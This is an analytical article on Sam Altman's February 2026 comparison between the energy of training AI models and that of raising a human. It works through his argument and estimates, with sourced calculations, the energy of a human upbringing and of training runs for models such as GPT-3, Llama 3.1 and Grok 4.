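# Sam Altman's February 2026 comparison of AI training energy with the energy of raising a human

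## What Altman said, and the argument it makes

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 20 February 2026, in an interview in New Delhi during the India AI Impact Summit, he objected to how people talk about the energy used to train AI models. He argued that people overlook the fact that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". A clip of his answer was circulating on social media by the next day, and much of the commentary on it was hostile.

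The remark is part of a longer dispute about AI's electricity use. Data centres, where AI models run, use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to TechSpot (2026). The International Energy Agency projects that this will rise to just under 3% by 2030, with AI responsible for a large part of the growth. Critics also object to the water that many data centres use for cooling. Altman addressed water and electricity in the same few minutes, ending with the comparison to a human being.

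### Training, inference and the watt-hour

Altman's argument depends on the distinction between training a model and running it. In training, computers feed a very large body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, check its predictions of what comes next, and correct the numbers slightly, repeating this until the predictions are good and the model is finished. Inference means running the finished model to handle a query (one request to a chatbot and its answer). Training uses energy once for each model, while inference uses more with every query. In Altman's analogy, a person's first 20 years are the training, and answering a question as an adult is the inference.

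People often confuse watts with watt-hours. A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the amount of energy used in an hour at a rate of one watt. A 10-watt bulb that burns for two minutes therefore uses about a third of a watt-hour. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman put an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh, which he compared to running an efficient bulb for a couple of minutes or an oven for a little over one second (quoted in Willison, 2025). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a million watt-hours, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a thousand MWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. Single answers are usually measured in watt-hours, training runs in MWh or GWh, and the consumption of whole countries in TWh.

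### The interview

The Indian Express, an English-language daily, hosted the conversation as one of its Express Adda events. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) gives the date and names the interviewer, Anant Goenka, executive director of the Indian Express Group. The newspaper's video is billed as 40 questions in 60 minutes, and the podcast edition, Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), lasts just over 50 minutes. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*, the passage on water and energy starts about 27 minutes into the video. Altman was speaking off the cuff, with a minute and a half or less for each question, so his wording should not be treated as a prepared statement. It still needs some close reading, because much of the dispute is about what he claimed.

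Business Today printed the longest version of the passage. It dates the interview to a Saturday, but the 20th was a Friday, the day given in Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026). Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an anonymous summary of the whole hour-long interview, places the passage after an exchange about putting data centres in space, an idea Altman dismissed for this decade.

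Altman first addressed the internet claim that ChatGPT uses "17 gallons of water for each query", calling it "completely untrue". He said the claim had some basis when data centres relied on evaporative cooling, which removes heat by letting water evaporate, but had none "now that we don't do that". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reports that 56% of data centres worldwide still use the method in some form.

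He then volunteered a complaint that he did accept. "What is fair, though, is the energy consumption, not per query, but in total", he said, because the world now uses so much AI. He called for a very quick move to "nuclear or wind and solar". Business Today and Quiroz-Gutierrez both report all three sources, but some retellings wrongly have him calling for nuclear power alone. The viral clip may have contributed to the error. Tom's Hardware pointed out, in fairness to Altman, that the clip left out his call for cleaner energy, so anyone who saw only the clip would have missed both the call and the concession that came with it.

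In the third exchange, Goenka referred to an earlier interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and asked whether a single ChatGPT query really uses as much energy as 1.5 iPhone battery charges (TechRound, 2026). In Business Today's version, the claim is one charge, down from an earlier estimate of ten. Neither Business Today nor TechSpot quotes Gates directly, so it is hard to know what he said or which model he had in mind. Altman replied, "There's no way it's anything close to that much", and said the true figure was "way, way, way less". His reply was right if the figure he published in June 2025, 0.34 Wh per query, is roughly correct. An iPhone battery holds about 14 Wh, so 1.5 charges is about 20 Wh, some 60 times that figure.

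Altman then compared AI with people. Goenka had asked about a single query, and Altman raised training himself. (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says he was replying to a question about the energy demands of training, but the question it reports is the one about phone charges.) He said it is "always unfair" that people discuss the energy it takes to train a model "relative to how much it costs a human to do one inference query", meaning a person answering one question. But a human takes energy to train as well, he said: "20 years of life and all of the food you eat during that time". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, some of the audience laughed.

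Besides the 20 years, Altman said, producing a person took the evolution of "the hundred billion people that have ever lived", who learned to avoid predators and to do science. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* includes the end of that sentence, "and then you took whatever you took", which several other versions omit. It seems to mean that a person's own consumption is added to the ancestors'. Altman then concluded that the "fair comparison" is how much energy ChatGPT needs "once its model is trained to answer that question versus a human". He said that "probably AI has already caught up on an energy efficiency basis", "measured that way".

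### The argument in four premises

Put in order, Altman's last answer comes to this:

1. Critics set the energy of training a model against the energy a person spends on one answer.
2. That is a mismatch, because the person had training too: 20 years of food and, behind that, the evolution of some 100 billion people.
3. The fair test sets a trained model's answer against a person's answer.
4. On that test, AI has probably caught up.

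Premises 1 and 2, if true, show that comparing a model's whole training with a person's single answer is lopsided, but they don't establish which comparison should replace it. One option is to leave training out on both sides, which gives premise 3. It would be just as even-handed to include training on both sides. The energy of the training run would be divided by the number of answers the model later gives, and the energy of the person's upbringing would be spread over whatever they go on to do. Each side would then add the energy of the answer itself.

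Suppose a model takes energy *T* to train, gives *N* answers before its owner retires it, and uses energy *e* on each. Altman's test counts only *e* per answer, while the fuller test counts *T*/*N* + *e*. If *N* is enormous, *T*/*N* may be so small beside *e* that the choice of test hardly matters, and a defender of Altman could say that this is true of a chatbot with a very large number of users. For a model that few people use, or that the company replaces after a few months, *T*/*N* could be most of the total. The same calculation applies to a person, with 20 years of food in place of the training run, but it is much less clear what to count as an "answer" in a human life. Altman did not say why he preferred to leave training out, though he may have thought the reason obvious.

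Premise 4 is a factual estimate, but Altman gave no figures for it in New Delhi. His 0.34 Wh figure partly covers the model's side, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he published it before OpenAI released GPT-5 and that consumption varies with the request, for example between generating an image and answering a question. He gave no figure for the human side. He also did not say what kind of question the person and the model would answer, or to what standard, and the estimate means little until someone specifies the same task, done equally well by both.

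Premise 4, the estimate that AI has caught up, does not depend on the 20 years or the 100 billion ancestors, which Altman brought in to discredit the comparison in premise 1. Many of the reactions attacked premise 2, but a reader who finds that premise silly or offensive has not thereby refuted premise 4. Agreeing that an upbringing counts as training also gives no reason, by itself, to believe that AI answers questions with less energy than people do.

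The food and the evolution in premise 2 can also be considered separately. The 20 years of food would have been enough to make the point that people aren't born with their adult abilities. The appeal to evolution is easier to challenge because, as Tom's Hardware objected, computers came out of the same human history, so the energy used in that history should be counted for them too.

### Two comparisons that the headlines merged

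Altman's answer makes two comparisons between people and machines. One is between raising a person and training a model. He said that both take a lot of energy, but not which takes more. The other is between the energy a person and a trained model use to answer a question. He claimed that AI had caught up with people only in this second comparison, and he qualified the claim with "probably" and "measured that way".

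Much of the coverage credited him with a bolder claim about the first comparison. Outlook Business, in the headline of *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient*, compared the efficiency of AI training with "the 20-year human learning cycle". Landymore's *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human* changed the subject from energy to time. Hostility does not explain all of this, because admirers also credited him with the bolder claim. Stellar Moments praised Altman for comparing the cost of training a model with the full cost of producing a human, a framing it called "genuinely useful".

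Altman did not say that training a model takes less energy than raising a child. That claim would be hard to defend, because training a leading model takes far more energy than one child's food.

An ellipsis may be partly to blame for the misreading of Altman's remark. On 21 February an X account named Chief Nerd posted the clip with a caption, reproduced by TechSpot and Tom's Hardware, that replaced "relative to how much it costs a human to do one inference query" with three dots. Those words complete the comparison Altman was calling unfair. Without them, the sentence does seem to compare the energy of training an AI model with the energy of training a human. The caption also ends at the 20 years of food, before the "fair comparison". The video included the missing words, as the transcription in Tom's Hardware shows, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and TechSpot printed the quotation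 without them.

### Whether he counts only the human's training

Other readers thought Altman's "fair comparison" was biased in AI's favor. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient because humans take '20 years'* quotes the words "that way" and calls the comparison hypocritical because Altman seems to count the person's entire life of energy use and training, but not the model's. TechRadar understood him similarly, as comparing the lifetime energy of a human with the energy an existing model uses for one more answer. On this reading, Altman complains about an unfair comparison and then proposes another one that favors his side.

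With that reading included, at least five comparisons are in play:

| Comparison | Counted for the model | Counted for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The one Altman calls unfair | The training run | One answer |
| The one he calls fair, read narrowly | One answer | One answer |
| The one he calls fair, as TweakTown reads it | One answer | One answer and the upbringing |
| The one in many headlines | The training run | The upbringing |
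| The one with training on both sides | One answer and a share of the training run | One answer and a share of the upbringing |

Altman's words do allow TweakTown's reading. He applied the qualifier "once its model is trained" only to ChatGPT, and for the other side of the comparison he said only "versus a human". He had also just spent the longest part of his answer on everything it takes to make a human, so a listener could reasonably think "measured that way" referred to all of it. Tom's Hardware understood him to be including evolution in the calculation that puts AI level with humans.

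Still, the narrow reading fits better. Altman began by objecting to a comparison that counted training for the model but not for the human, and the natural fix is to treat the two alike. Counting only the human's training would repeat, in reverse, the fault he had just named. Business Today also understood him to be comparing a trained model with a trained human on the same task.

Altman's choice of "caught up" is also evidence, because people usually say it of a close race. Twenty years of food comes to many megawatt-hours, while a ChatGPT answer, by his own figure, takes a fraction of one watt-hour. If he had meant to count the whole upbringing toward a single human answer, AI would be ahead by a factor of millions, and "probably" would be a strange word to use. This isn't decisive, because he might have meant to count only a share of the upbringing toward each of a lifetime of answers,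 which would make the gap much smaller. But he doesn't mention dividing it up in the passage, and that seems a lot to read into "versus a human".

So the charge of hypocrisy probably rests on a misreading, though one that Altman invited. A better complaint is that he spoke at length about the food, the years and the ancestors that go into a person, but never said how much energy goes into training a model. Under the narrow reading, his "fair comparison" then leaves out training energy altogether, which is convenient for someone whose company pays for training runs.

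### Whether critics make the comparison he calls unfair

Premise 1 is a claim about what other people say. Altman didn't name anyone who makes the comparison, and his word "always" suggests that it is widespread.

Writers on computing do make a similar comparison. They often remark that the human brain runs on about 20 watts while the chips that imitate some of its abilities draw megawatts. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, for example, commentators compared the 20 watts or so of Lee's brain with an estimated megawatt for the machine. That example fits premise 1 poorly, because Lee and AlphaGo had both finished their training and the figures cover only the power each used while playing. It is closer to the comparison Altman calls fair. His objection applies when the megawatts belong to a cluster of chips that is still training a model, because the power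 used for learning is then compared with the power used to run a brain that has already been fed for two decades. People do make that version of the comparison, and Altman has a point against them.

Most complaints about AI's energy use compare it with other machines or with the electricity supply, and do not mention human beings. The University of Oxford's *Will Britain's AI revolution affect its net zero aims?* (2025) warns of strain on the grid and on climate targets, and says a ChatGPT query takes ten times the energy of a Google search. Goenka used a phone battery for comparison. In Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Chien said that computing had been the tiniest part of the economy's power use for most of his 40-year career and could reach 10% or 12% of the world's power by 2030, which he found both exciting and frightening. The same article compared OpenAI's planned data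 centres, which run to many gigawatts, with the peak demand of New York City and San Diego combined. Business Today said that by the end of the decade, AI-driven data processing in the United States may use more electricity than the production of aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals combined.

None of these complaints contains the mismatch in premise 1. Chien's worry is about how much electricity computing will use, and it would remain even if every ChatGPT answer used less energy than a human one. TechRadar made this its main criticism of Altman, arguing that people obviously use energy too, but billions of AI queries a day add new demand. The Oxford comparison with a Google search can be challenged on its numbers, but not for leaving out the years it takes to raise a child.

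Premise 1 therefore describes a real but fairly narrow group of critics, and Altman's "always" overstates how common their comparison is. Two answers earlier, he had already granted the more usual complaint, saying that the fair concern was energy "in total". His remedy was new power stations, which has nothing to do with how efficiently people think.

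## The energy it takes to raise a person

The energy needed for the 20-year upbringing in Altman's comparison depends on which energy is counted. The child's brain alone uses about 3.5 MWh over the 20 years. An average American's share of all the energy the country uses over the same period is more than 400 times as much. Two other reasonable choices, counting the food the child eats or counting that food plus the fuel used to produce it, give totals in between.

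### The brain alone

An adult brain's 20 watts come to about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 to 25% of the body's energy intake, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. (A kilocalorie, or kcal, is the "calorie" on food labels and equals 1.163 Wh.) Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so:

20 W × 175,000 hours = 3,500,000 Wh = 3.5 MWh

This is probably a little low, because a child's brain uses more energy than an adult's for much of childhood. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) estimated the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, from birth to adulthood. They combined existing PET scans, which show how fast tissue takes up glucose, with MRI measurements of brain volume. They found that the brain takes about 35% of a newborn boy's daily energy and 39% of a newborn girl's, and that the share rises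 to 43 or 44% in childhood before falling towards the adult level. Researchers had previously believed that the share peaked at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body.

The brain's share of the body's energy use peaks at about age four. Its absolute use peaks at about five, when it uses twice as much glucose as an adult's brain, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014). A later MRI study, *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, found that blood flow to the brain peaks at 5.6 years, which is consistent with that timing.

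It is hard to say exactly how much this adds. If the brain ran at double the adult rate for all 20 years, the total would be 7 MWh, but the brain is near its peak rate for only a few of those years. The peak may also be lower than 40 W, since 43% of a typical four-year-old boy's energy needs is only about 28 W. A total between 3.5 and 5 MWh seems about right.

### The whole body

Altman did not limit himself to the brain. He counted all the food a person eats, in Fortune (2026)'s transcription, "before you get smart". That means the whole body, for which the usual round figure is 100 W. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of what computer engineers can learn from biology, uses it to estimate the energy people spend on learning. Over 20 years it gives:

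100 W × 175,000 hours = 17,500,000 Wh = 17.5 MWh

A standard diet of 2,000 kcal a day gives nearly the same answer. That is 2,326 Wh a day, an average of 97 W, or 17 MWh over the 20 years.

The 100 W figure is an average over the whole day, including activity. Foxxe Labs, a website that works out the same two totals, makes the common mistake of describing it as the power of a body at rest. Resting metabolism is usually only about 50 to 70% of total daily energy use, according to *Daily energy expenditure through the human life course* by Pontzer, Yamada and colleagues.

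Both sums assume 2,000 kcal a day, which is more than a toddler eats. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates children's energy needs at each age from studies of 801 boys and 808 girls. Those studies tracked heart rate or used doubly labelled water, which contains rare isotopes. Researchers give a child the water and calculate energy use from how quickly the isotopes leave the body. A boy in his second year needs about 950 kcal a day and a 17-year-old boy about 3,400. For girls the range is about 865 to 2,500.

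FAO's figures from the first birthday to the eighteenth add up to 13.1 million kcal for a boy and 11.3 million for a girl. Altman's 20 years also include the first year of life, which adds roughly 0.2 million kcal, and ages 18 and 19. If 18- and 19-year-olds eat as much as 17-year-olds, those two years add 2.5 million kcal for a boy and 1.8 million for a girl. The totals are then about 15.8 million kcal (18.4 MWh) for a boy and 13.3 million kcal (15.5 MWh) for a girl, an average of 17 MWh.

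Adjusting for how much children eat at different ages barely changes the total, because small children eat far less than 2,000 kcal a day but teenagers, especially boys, eat enough more to make up for it. Activity has a larger effect. From age six, FAO raises or lowers its figures by 15% for children who are more or less active than average, which gives a range of about 15 to 19 MWh.

Anthropologists have made a similar estimate for children in foraging societies. Hrdy (2004), in *Comes the Child before Man*, reports a 1994 calculation by Hillard Kaplan, based on data from such societies, that it takes some 13 million kilocalories (about 15 MWh) to raise a child until it produces as much food as it eats, which may not happen until 18 or later. This is close to FAO's figures for the same years, though the agreement is partly luck. Forager children are smaller, averaging about 25 kg at age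 ten compared with over 30 kg for FAO's reference children, but may well be more active.

*A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) describes how this food is spread over a lifetime in three foraging societies, the Ache and Hiwi of South America and the Hadza of East Africa. By age 15, children had eaten over 25% of the food they could expect to eat in a lifetime but had obtained less than 5% of the food they would ever obtain. The consumption figures are estimates from body weight and the group's total production, and Kaplan and colleagues suspect that the Hadza figures are too high. Even so, it is fairly clear that other people have to supply most of a child's 13 million kcal.

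### The fuel behind the food, and a share of everything else

The 17 MWh excludes the energy used by farm machinery, fertiliser factories, food processing, lorries and refrigerators. Estimates for the United States commonly range from about seven to ten units of this energy for each unit of food energy, depending partly on whether they include home refrigeration and cooking. At ten to one, 17 MWh of food requires another 170 MWh, for a total of about 190 MWh.

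The American ratio can't apply everywhere. An average resident of India accounts for roughly 8 MWh of energy a year for all purposes, or 160 MWh over 20 years, which is less than the 170 MWh that American-style food production alone would need. A ratio of three to one, chosen only to illustrate a less mechanised food system, gives a total of about 70 MWh.

The widest of the four boundaries gives the child an equal share of all the energy its country uses, including heating, transport, industry and hospitals. In round figures for the early 2020s, that is about 77 MWh a year per person in the United States, 21 MWh for the world as a whole and 8 MWh in India. Multiplied by 20, these come to about 1,500, 420 and 160 MWh. (National energy statistics leave out food itself, which would add another 17 MWh or so.)

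| Boundary | What it includes | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only | The brain's own energy use, at 20 W | 3.5 MWh, or up to about 5 MWh with a correction for childhood |
| Whole body | All the food the person eats | About 17 MWh (15 to 19 MWh, depending on activity) |
| Food supply | The food, plus the fuel used to produce and deliver it | About 70 MWh at three to one, 190 MWh at ten to one |
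| National share | An equal share of all the energy the country uses | India 160 MWh, world average 420 MWh, United States 1,500 MWh |

The national share is the hardest of these to interpret. It assigns a two-year-old a full share of the energy used for American steelmaking, air travel and the armed forces. It also includes the electricity that American data centres use to train AI models, so some of the energy for AI training is counted as energy for raising a human. It leaves out energy used abroad to make imported goods.

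More fundamentally, it is an average, which assigns each person a share of all the energy the country uses. The energy that a child adds to the country's total is probably a good deal smaller. A family that has a second baby buys more food and runs more laundry, but it was already heating the house, and the roads and street lights were already there. The figure also doesn't track how much a child learns. An American upbringing uses over nine times as much energy as an Indian one on this measure, but an American child doesn't learn nine times as much.

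### Why a kilowatt-hour of food is not a kilowatt-hour of electricity

All the figures in the table are in megawatt-hours, which makes the rows look more comparable than they are. A kilowatt-hour (kWh, a thousand Wh) of food, fuel or electricity is the same amount of energy, but the three differ in what people can do with them and in what it takes to supply them.

Electricity is more versatile than fuel or food. It can run a motor or a computer chip with little loss, whereas fuel has to go through an engine or a power station first. A typical fossil-fuel power station turns around 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so each kWh of electricity takes about 2.5 kWh of fuel. Food is useful only to people and animals, and in a rich country it may take 10 kWh of fuel to put 1 kWh of food on the table.

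This matters because people measure the training of an AI model in electricity and the raising of a child in food. There are at least three ways to convert 17 MWh of food into electricity:

- Treat the two as equal, as most back-of-envelope comparisons do. The answer is 17 MWh.
- Ask how much electricity a power station could make by burning the food. At 40% efficiency, the answer is about 7 MWh.
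- Ask how much electricity a power station could have made from the fuel used to produce the food. At the American ratio of ten to one, that is 40% of 170 MWh, or about 70 MWh.

The choice of conversion can therefore change the result by a factor of ten for the same child. The last method seems the best of the three for someone worried about fossil fuels, because it compares the demands that food and electricity make on the same supply. It works less well where the electricity comes from wind or solar power, since there is no fuel to compare. A factor of ten is too small to close the gap between the energy in one child's food and the energy used to train a leading model. For a small model, it could determine which uses more, because Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside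 it).

### Which of these is "training"

If training means formal education, even the whole-body figure is much too large, because most of that energy is used outside school. An American pupil spends about 15,000 hours in school over 13 years, at 180 days a year and six and a half hours a day. That is under 9% of the 20 years. At 100 W, the body uses 1.5 MWh in that time, of which the brain uses about 0.3 MWh.

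Growth takes less than one might expect. FAO puts the energy stored in new tissue at about 2 kcal per gram of weight gained. A boy who gains 59 kg between his first and eighteenth birthdays stores roughly 117,000 kcal, less than 1% of what he eats in those years. (Building the tissue takes some further energy, which FAO's method counts as part of the body's ordinary expenditure.)

School is a poor measure of how much children learn, since they learn to talk before they get there. The brain's energy use peaks at around age five, when its growth is nearly complete, so growth doesn't explain the peak. Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers* reports Kuzawa's explanation that young children maintain many extra connections between brain cells to support rapid learning. On that account, some of the most energy-intensive learning of a person's life happens in the preschool years,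 much of it during what adults would call play, so it would be a mistake to subtract play from the total.

The argument for counting the whole body's energy is that a brain cannot learn without a body. The heart and lungs keep the brain alive, and the eyes, hands and legs supply it with things to learn from. Olin-Ammentorp's review uses 100 W because the entire body may be involved in gathering the information that learning requires, but it uses only the brain's 20 W to estimate the energy of a spoken word. Similarly, a full account of a training run includes the electricity for cooling and networking, though neither adjusts the model's parameters.

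An argument against counting a child's food as training energy is that the child would have eaten it anyway. A child who never learned to read would need about as many calories as one who did, and thinking hard uses little extra energy. The food also sustains the child's whole life, including friendships and play, and people would want children to have that life even if it taught them nothing useful, whereas a training run has no purpose apart from the model it produces. Counting all 17 MWh as training energy assigns none to the rest of childhood, and there is no obviously correct way to divide it.

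Anthropologists disagree about whether humans have such long childhoods because they have so much to learn. Kaplan and colleagues think so. In their theory, human foragers depend on nutritious foods that take many years to learn to get, and adults make up for those years by producing far more than they eat. If that is right, feeding a child for 18 years is largely an investment in training.

Hrdy doubts that childhood first became long because of learning. She argues that human mothers have always had help from relatives and others in feeding their young, and that this help allowed children to mature slowly without starving. Her best evidence comes from birds. In a comparison of 261 species, parents and helpers in species that often breed cooperatively fed their young for just over 50 days after they left the nest, compared with just over 20 days in species that never do. No one attributes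 this difference to how much the young had to learn. On this view, a long childhood could have come first and learning filled it later, though Hrdy accepts that slow growth and larger brains may have evolved together once the process had started. The evidence from birds is suggestive, but she concedes that nobody has done the same analysis for mammals.

The 20-year limit is somewhat arbitrary too. Pontzer and colleagues analysed measurements from 6,421 people in 29 countries and found that energy use adjusted for body size is about 50% above the adult level at age one and settles at the adult level at about 20. Altman's number therefore has some basis in metabolism, but it has less basis in learning. Kaplan and colleagues found that male foragers keep getting better at obtaining food until mid-adulthood. Olin-Ammentorp points out that people, unlike today's AI models, have no separate phases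 for training and use, because they can apply what they learn immediately and keep learning as they work. A 35-year-old surgeon is still in training by most standards, so counting all of that training would add another 15 years of food energy.

For Altman's analogy, the whole-body figure of about 17 MWh still seems the best choice. It matches what he said, varies little with where the child lives, and includes the rest of the body, which a learning brain needs. It is probably an upper limit on the food energy that goes into training by age 20, since the child would need a good part of that food even without learning anything. The two wider boundaries are also legitimate, but only if equally wide ones are used for the model. A total for the child that includes tractors and fertiliser should be compared with a total for the model that includes the factories that made its chips, and a child's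 share of national energy use should be compared with a total that includes the engineers' offices, commutes and homes.

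## The energy it takes to train a model

Training a leading AI model takes far more energy than raising a child. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about as much as raising 74 children, assuming each uses 100 W for 20 years, or 17.5 MWh. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, probably took as much as raising nearly 18,000. Both figures cover only the final run that produced the model, and developers usually use much more energy on the research around it. But a company can copy a finished model using almost no energy and use the copies to answer an enormous number of questions, so the training energy per answer may still be small.

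### Estimating the energy of a run

Developers seldom publish the electricity that a training run used, but outsiders can work it out if they know the hardware and how long it ran. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out the usual formula:

energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × overhead

Engineers measure a data centre's energy overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the electricity the centre uses to the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.10 means that cooling and other losses add 10% to the electricity the computers use. The American average in 2020 was 1.59, but large cloud companies had much lower PUEs.

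For GPT-3, the inputs are 10,000 chips, 330 W per chip, 14.8 days (355 hours) and a PUE of 1.10:

10,000 × 330 W × 355 hours × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 MWh

Patterson and colleagues give 1,287 MWh; the difference is due to rounding. This is one of the better figures available, because OpenAI measured the power, the speed of the chips, the total computation and the PUE. The exact number of chips matters less than the chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run), because half as many chips would have taken about twice as long.

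Meta disclosed the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that it released in 2024. Its model card (a fact sheet that comes with a model), as reproduced by NVIDIA, lists 30.84 million chip-hours at 700 W:

30,840,000 chip-hours × 700 W ≈ 21.6 GWh

Meta used over 16,000 chips, according to NVIDIA, which makes the run roughly 80 days long.

The figures for GPT-3 and Llama cover different things. GPT-3's 330 W is a measured average that includes each chip's share of the server's memory, fans and network equipment. Llama's 700 W is the maximum power rating of the chip alone, so the 21.6 GWh doesn't seem to include any overhead. The copy of the model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* describes the power figure as adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, but 700 W is the unadjusted rating.

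The research institute Epoch AI applies three corrections to this kind of figure. It multiplies by 2.03 to include the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about 0.75 because chips average less than their maximum power during training. Together these raise the total by about 80%, which would put Llama's run at roughly 39 GWh.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

| Model | Energy of the final run | Upbringings at 17.5 MWh | Basis |
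|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.287 GWh | 74 | Patterson and colleagues' calculation from OpenAI's measurements |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 50 GWh | 2,900 | Outside estimates, with no figure from OpenAI |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 21.6 GWh | 1,200 | Meta's disclosed chip-hours and power rating |
| The same, with Epoch AI's corrections | About 39 GWh | 2,250 | Meta's chip-hours, with the rest inferred |
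| Grok 4 (2025) | About 310 GWh | 17,700 | Epoch AI's inference from xAI's public statements |

The 50 GWh figure for GPT-4 is a common outside estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. Epoch AI estimates that the run drew 19 MW. At that power, it would have taken about 110 days to use 50 GWh, which is long but not implausible. By Epoch AI's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice as much computation as GPT-4, but it probably used somewhat less energy. Newer chips would explain most of this gain in efficiency.

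The figure for Grok 4 is even less certain. Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours from xAI's statements about the resources used for Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up since. It then applied its three corrections to get 310 GWh, about as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the number of chip-hours could be far off.

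Outside estimates have been badly wrong before. Patterson and colleagues describe an earlier estimate for a Google project that searched automatically for a better model design. The outsiders assumed that Google had tested each design at full size, but it had used small stand-in tasks. Their energy estimate was almost 19 times too high even for an average data centre, and their emissions estimate was 88 times too high for Google's. Epoch AI's method is more accurate for GPT-3, giving 4.8 MW, about a third above the 3.6 MW implied by OpenAI's measurements. Even if the Grok 4 figure were 88 times too high, the run would still have taken as much energy as 200 upbringings.

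In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Leading developers don't appear to have published energy figures for their 2026 models, so any figure for those is a projection. The power drawn by the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year, according to Epoch AI. Grok 3, released in February 2025, drew about 110 MW. At that rate of growth, a leading run a year later would have drawn about 230 MW and used about 550 GWh in 100 days, or as much as 32,000 upbringings.

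Individual models don't always follow the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Training Meta's Llama 4 models took 7.38 million chip-hours, according to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*, less than a quarter of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

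### The run against the child

Training a leading model takes far more energy than raising a person, and changing what counts as the child's energy makes little difference to this. The fuel used to supply an American child's food might have generated about 70 MWh of electricity. By that measure, training Llama took as much energy as raising about 310 children, and training Grok 4 as much as raising about 4,400. A child comes out slightly above GPT-3 only when assigned an equal share of all American energy use, which is 1,500 MWh over 20 years, and that figure is mostly fuel, while GPT-3's is electricity. Even by this measure, training Grok 4 took as much energy as raising more than 200 American children.

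The energy needed to train a small model can be closer to the energy needed to raise a human. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a model with ten billion parameters, which implies about 22 MWh for the model. But this estimate seems to hold only for models trained on relatively little text. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words into which the text is divided), so even a small model can take a lot of energy to train if it is trained on a lot of text.

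Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, took 86 MWh to train in 2019, about four times Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 22 MWh. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model on Meta's model card, has eight billion parameters and took 1.46 million chip-hours. At 700 W per chip, that is about 1 GWh, or 58 times the energy of raising a human, excluding overhead. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. At the same energy for each parameter and token, 22 MWh would train a ten-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion tokens, less than 2% as much text.

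A child learns language from far fewer words than Llama was trained on. Olin-Ammentorp counts about two tokens to a word and puts ordinary conversation at about 200 words a minute. Llama's 15 trillion training tokens are then about 7.5 trillion words. A child who heard uninterrupted talk for 12 hours a day would hear about one billion words by the age of 20, so Llama's training text was over 7,000 times as long. Real children hear much less than a billion words and speak fluently long before 20.

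Olin-Ammentorp attributes part of the gap in energy to how learning works in each case. The brain changes mainly in the regions involved in a particular experience. The standard method for training a language model adjusts all of its parameters using all of the data, because nobody has found a selective method that works as well. The comparison of word counts is still somewhat unfair to the model. A child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, while Llama's text covers several languages, computer code and more subjects than any one person could study. (People also had to write that text, which raises the question of whether their energy belongs in the model's total.)

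### What the final run leaves out

Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the final training run uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model, because it often takes many attempts to get the setup right. Developers also run experiments to find out which ideas work, train models they never release, and use existing models to write artificial text, called synthetic data, for training new ones.

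The best evidence on these costs is financial. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. For OpenAI in 2024, this meant about $500 million out of $5 billion.

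If energy use followed spending, developing a model would take roughly four to ten times as much energy as its final run. That range is probably a little high because, as Denain and Wu point out, research chips spend more time idle, waiting for the next experiment or for someone to fix a failed one, and idle chips draw less power. The estimated costs of the final runs are also very uncertain. Still, it seems likely that development takes several times as much energy as the final run. For Grok 4, a factor of ten would mean about 3,100 GWh, though this is only an illustration because xAI isn't one of the three companies.

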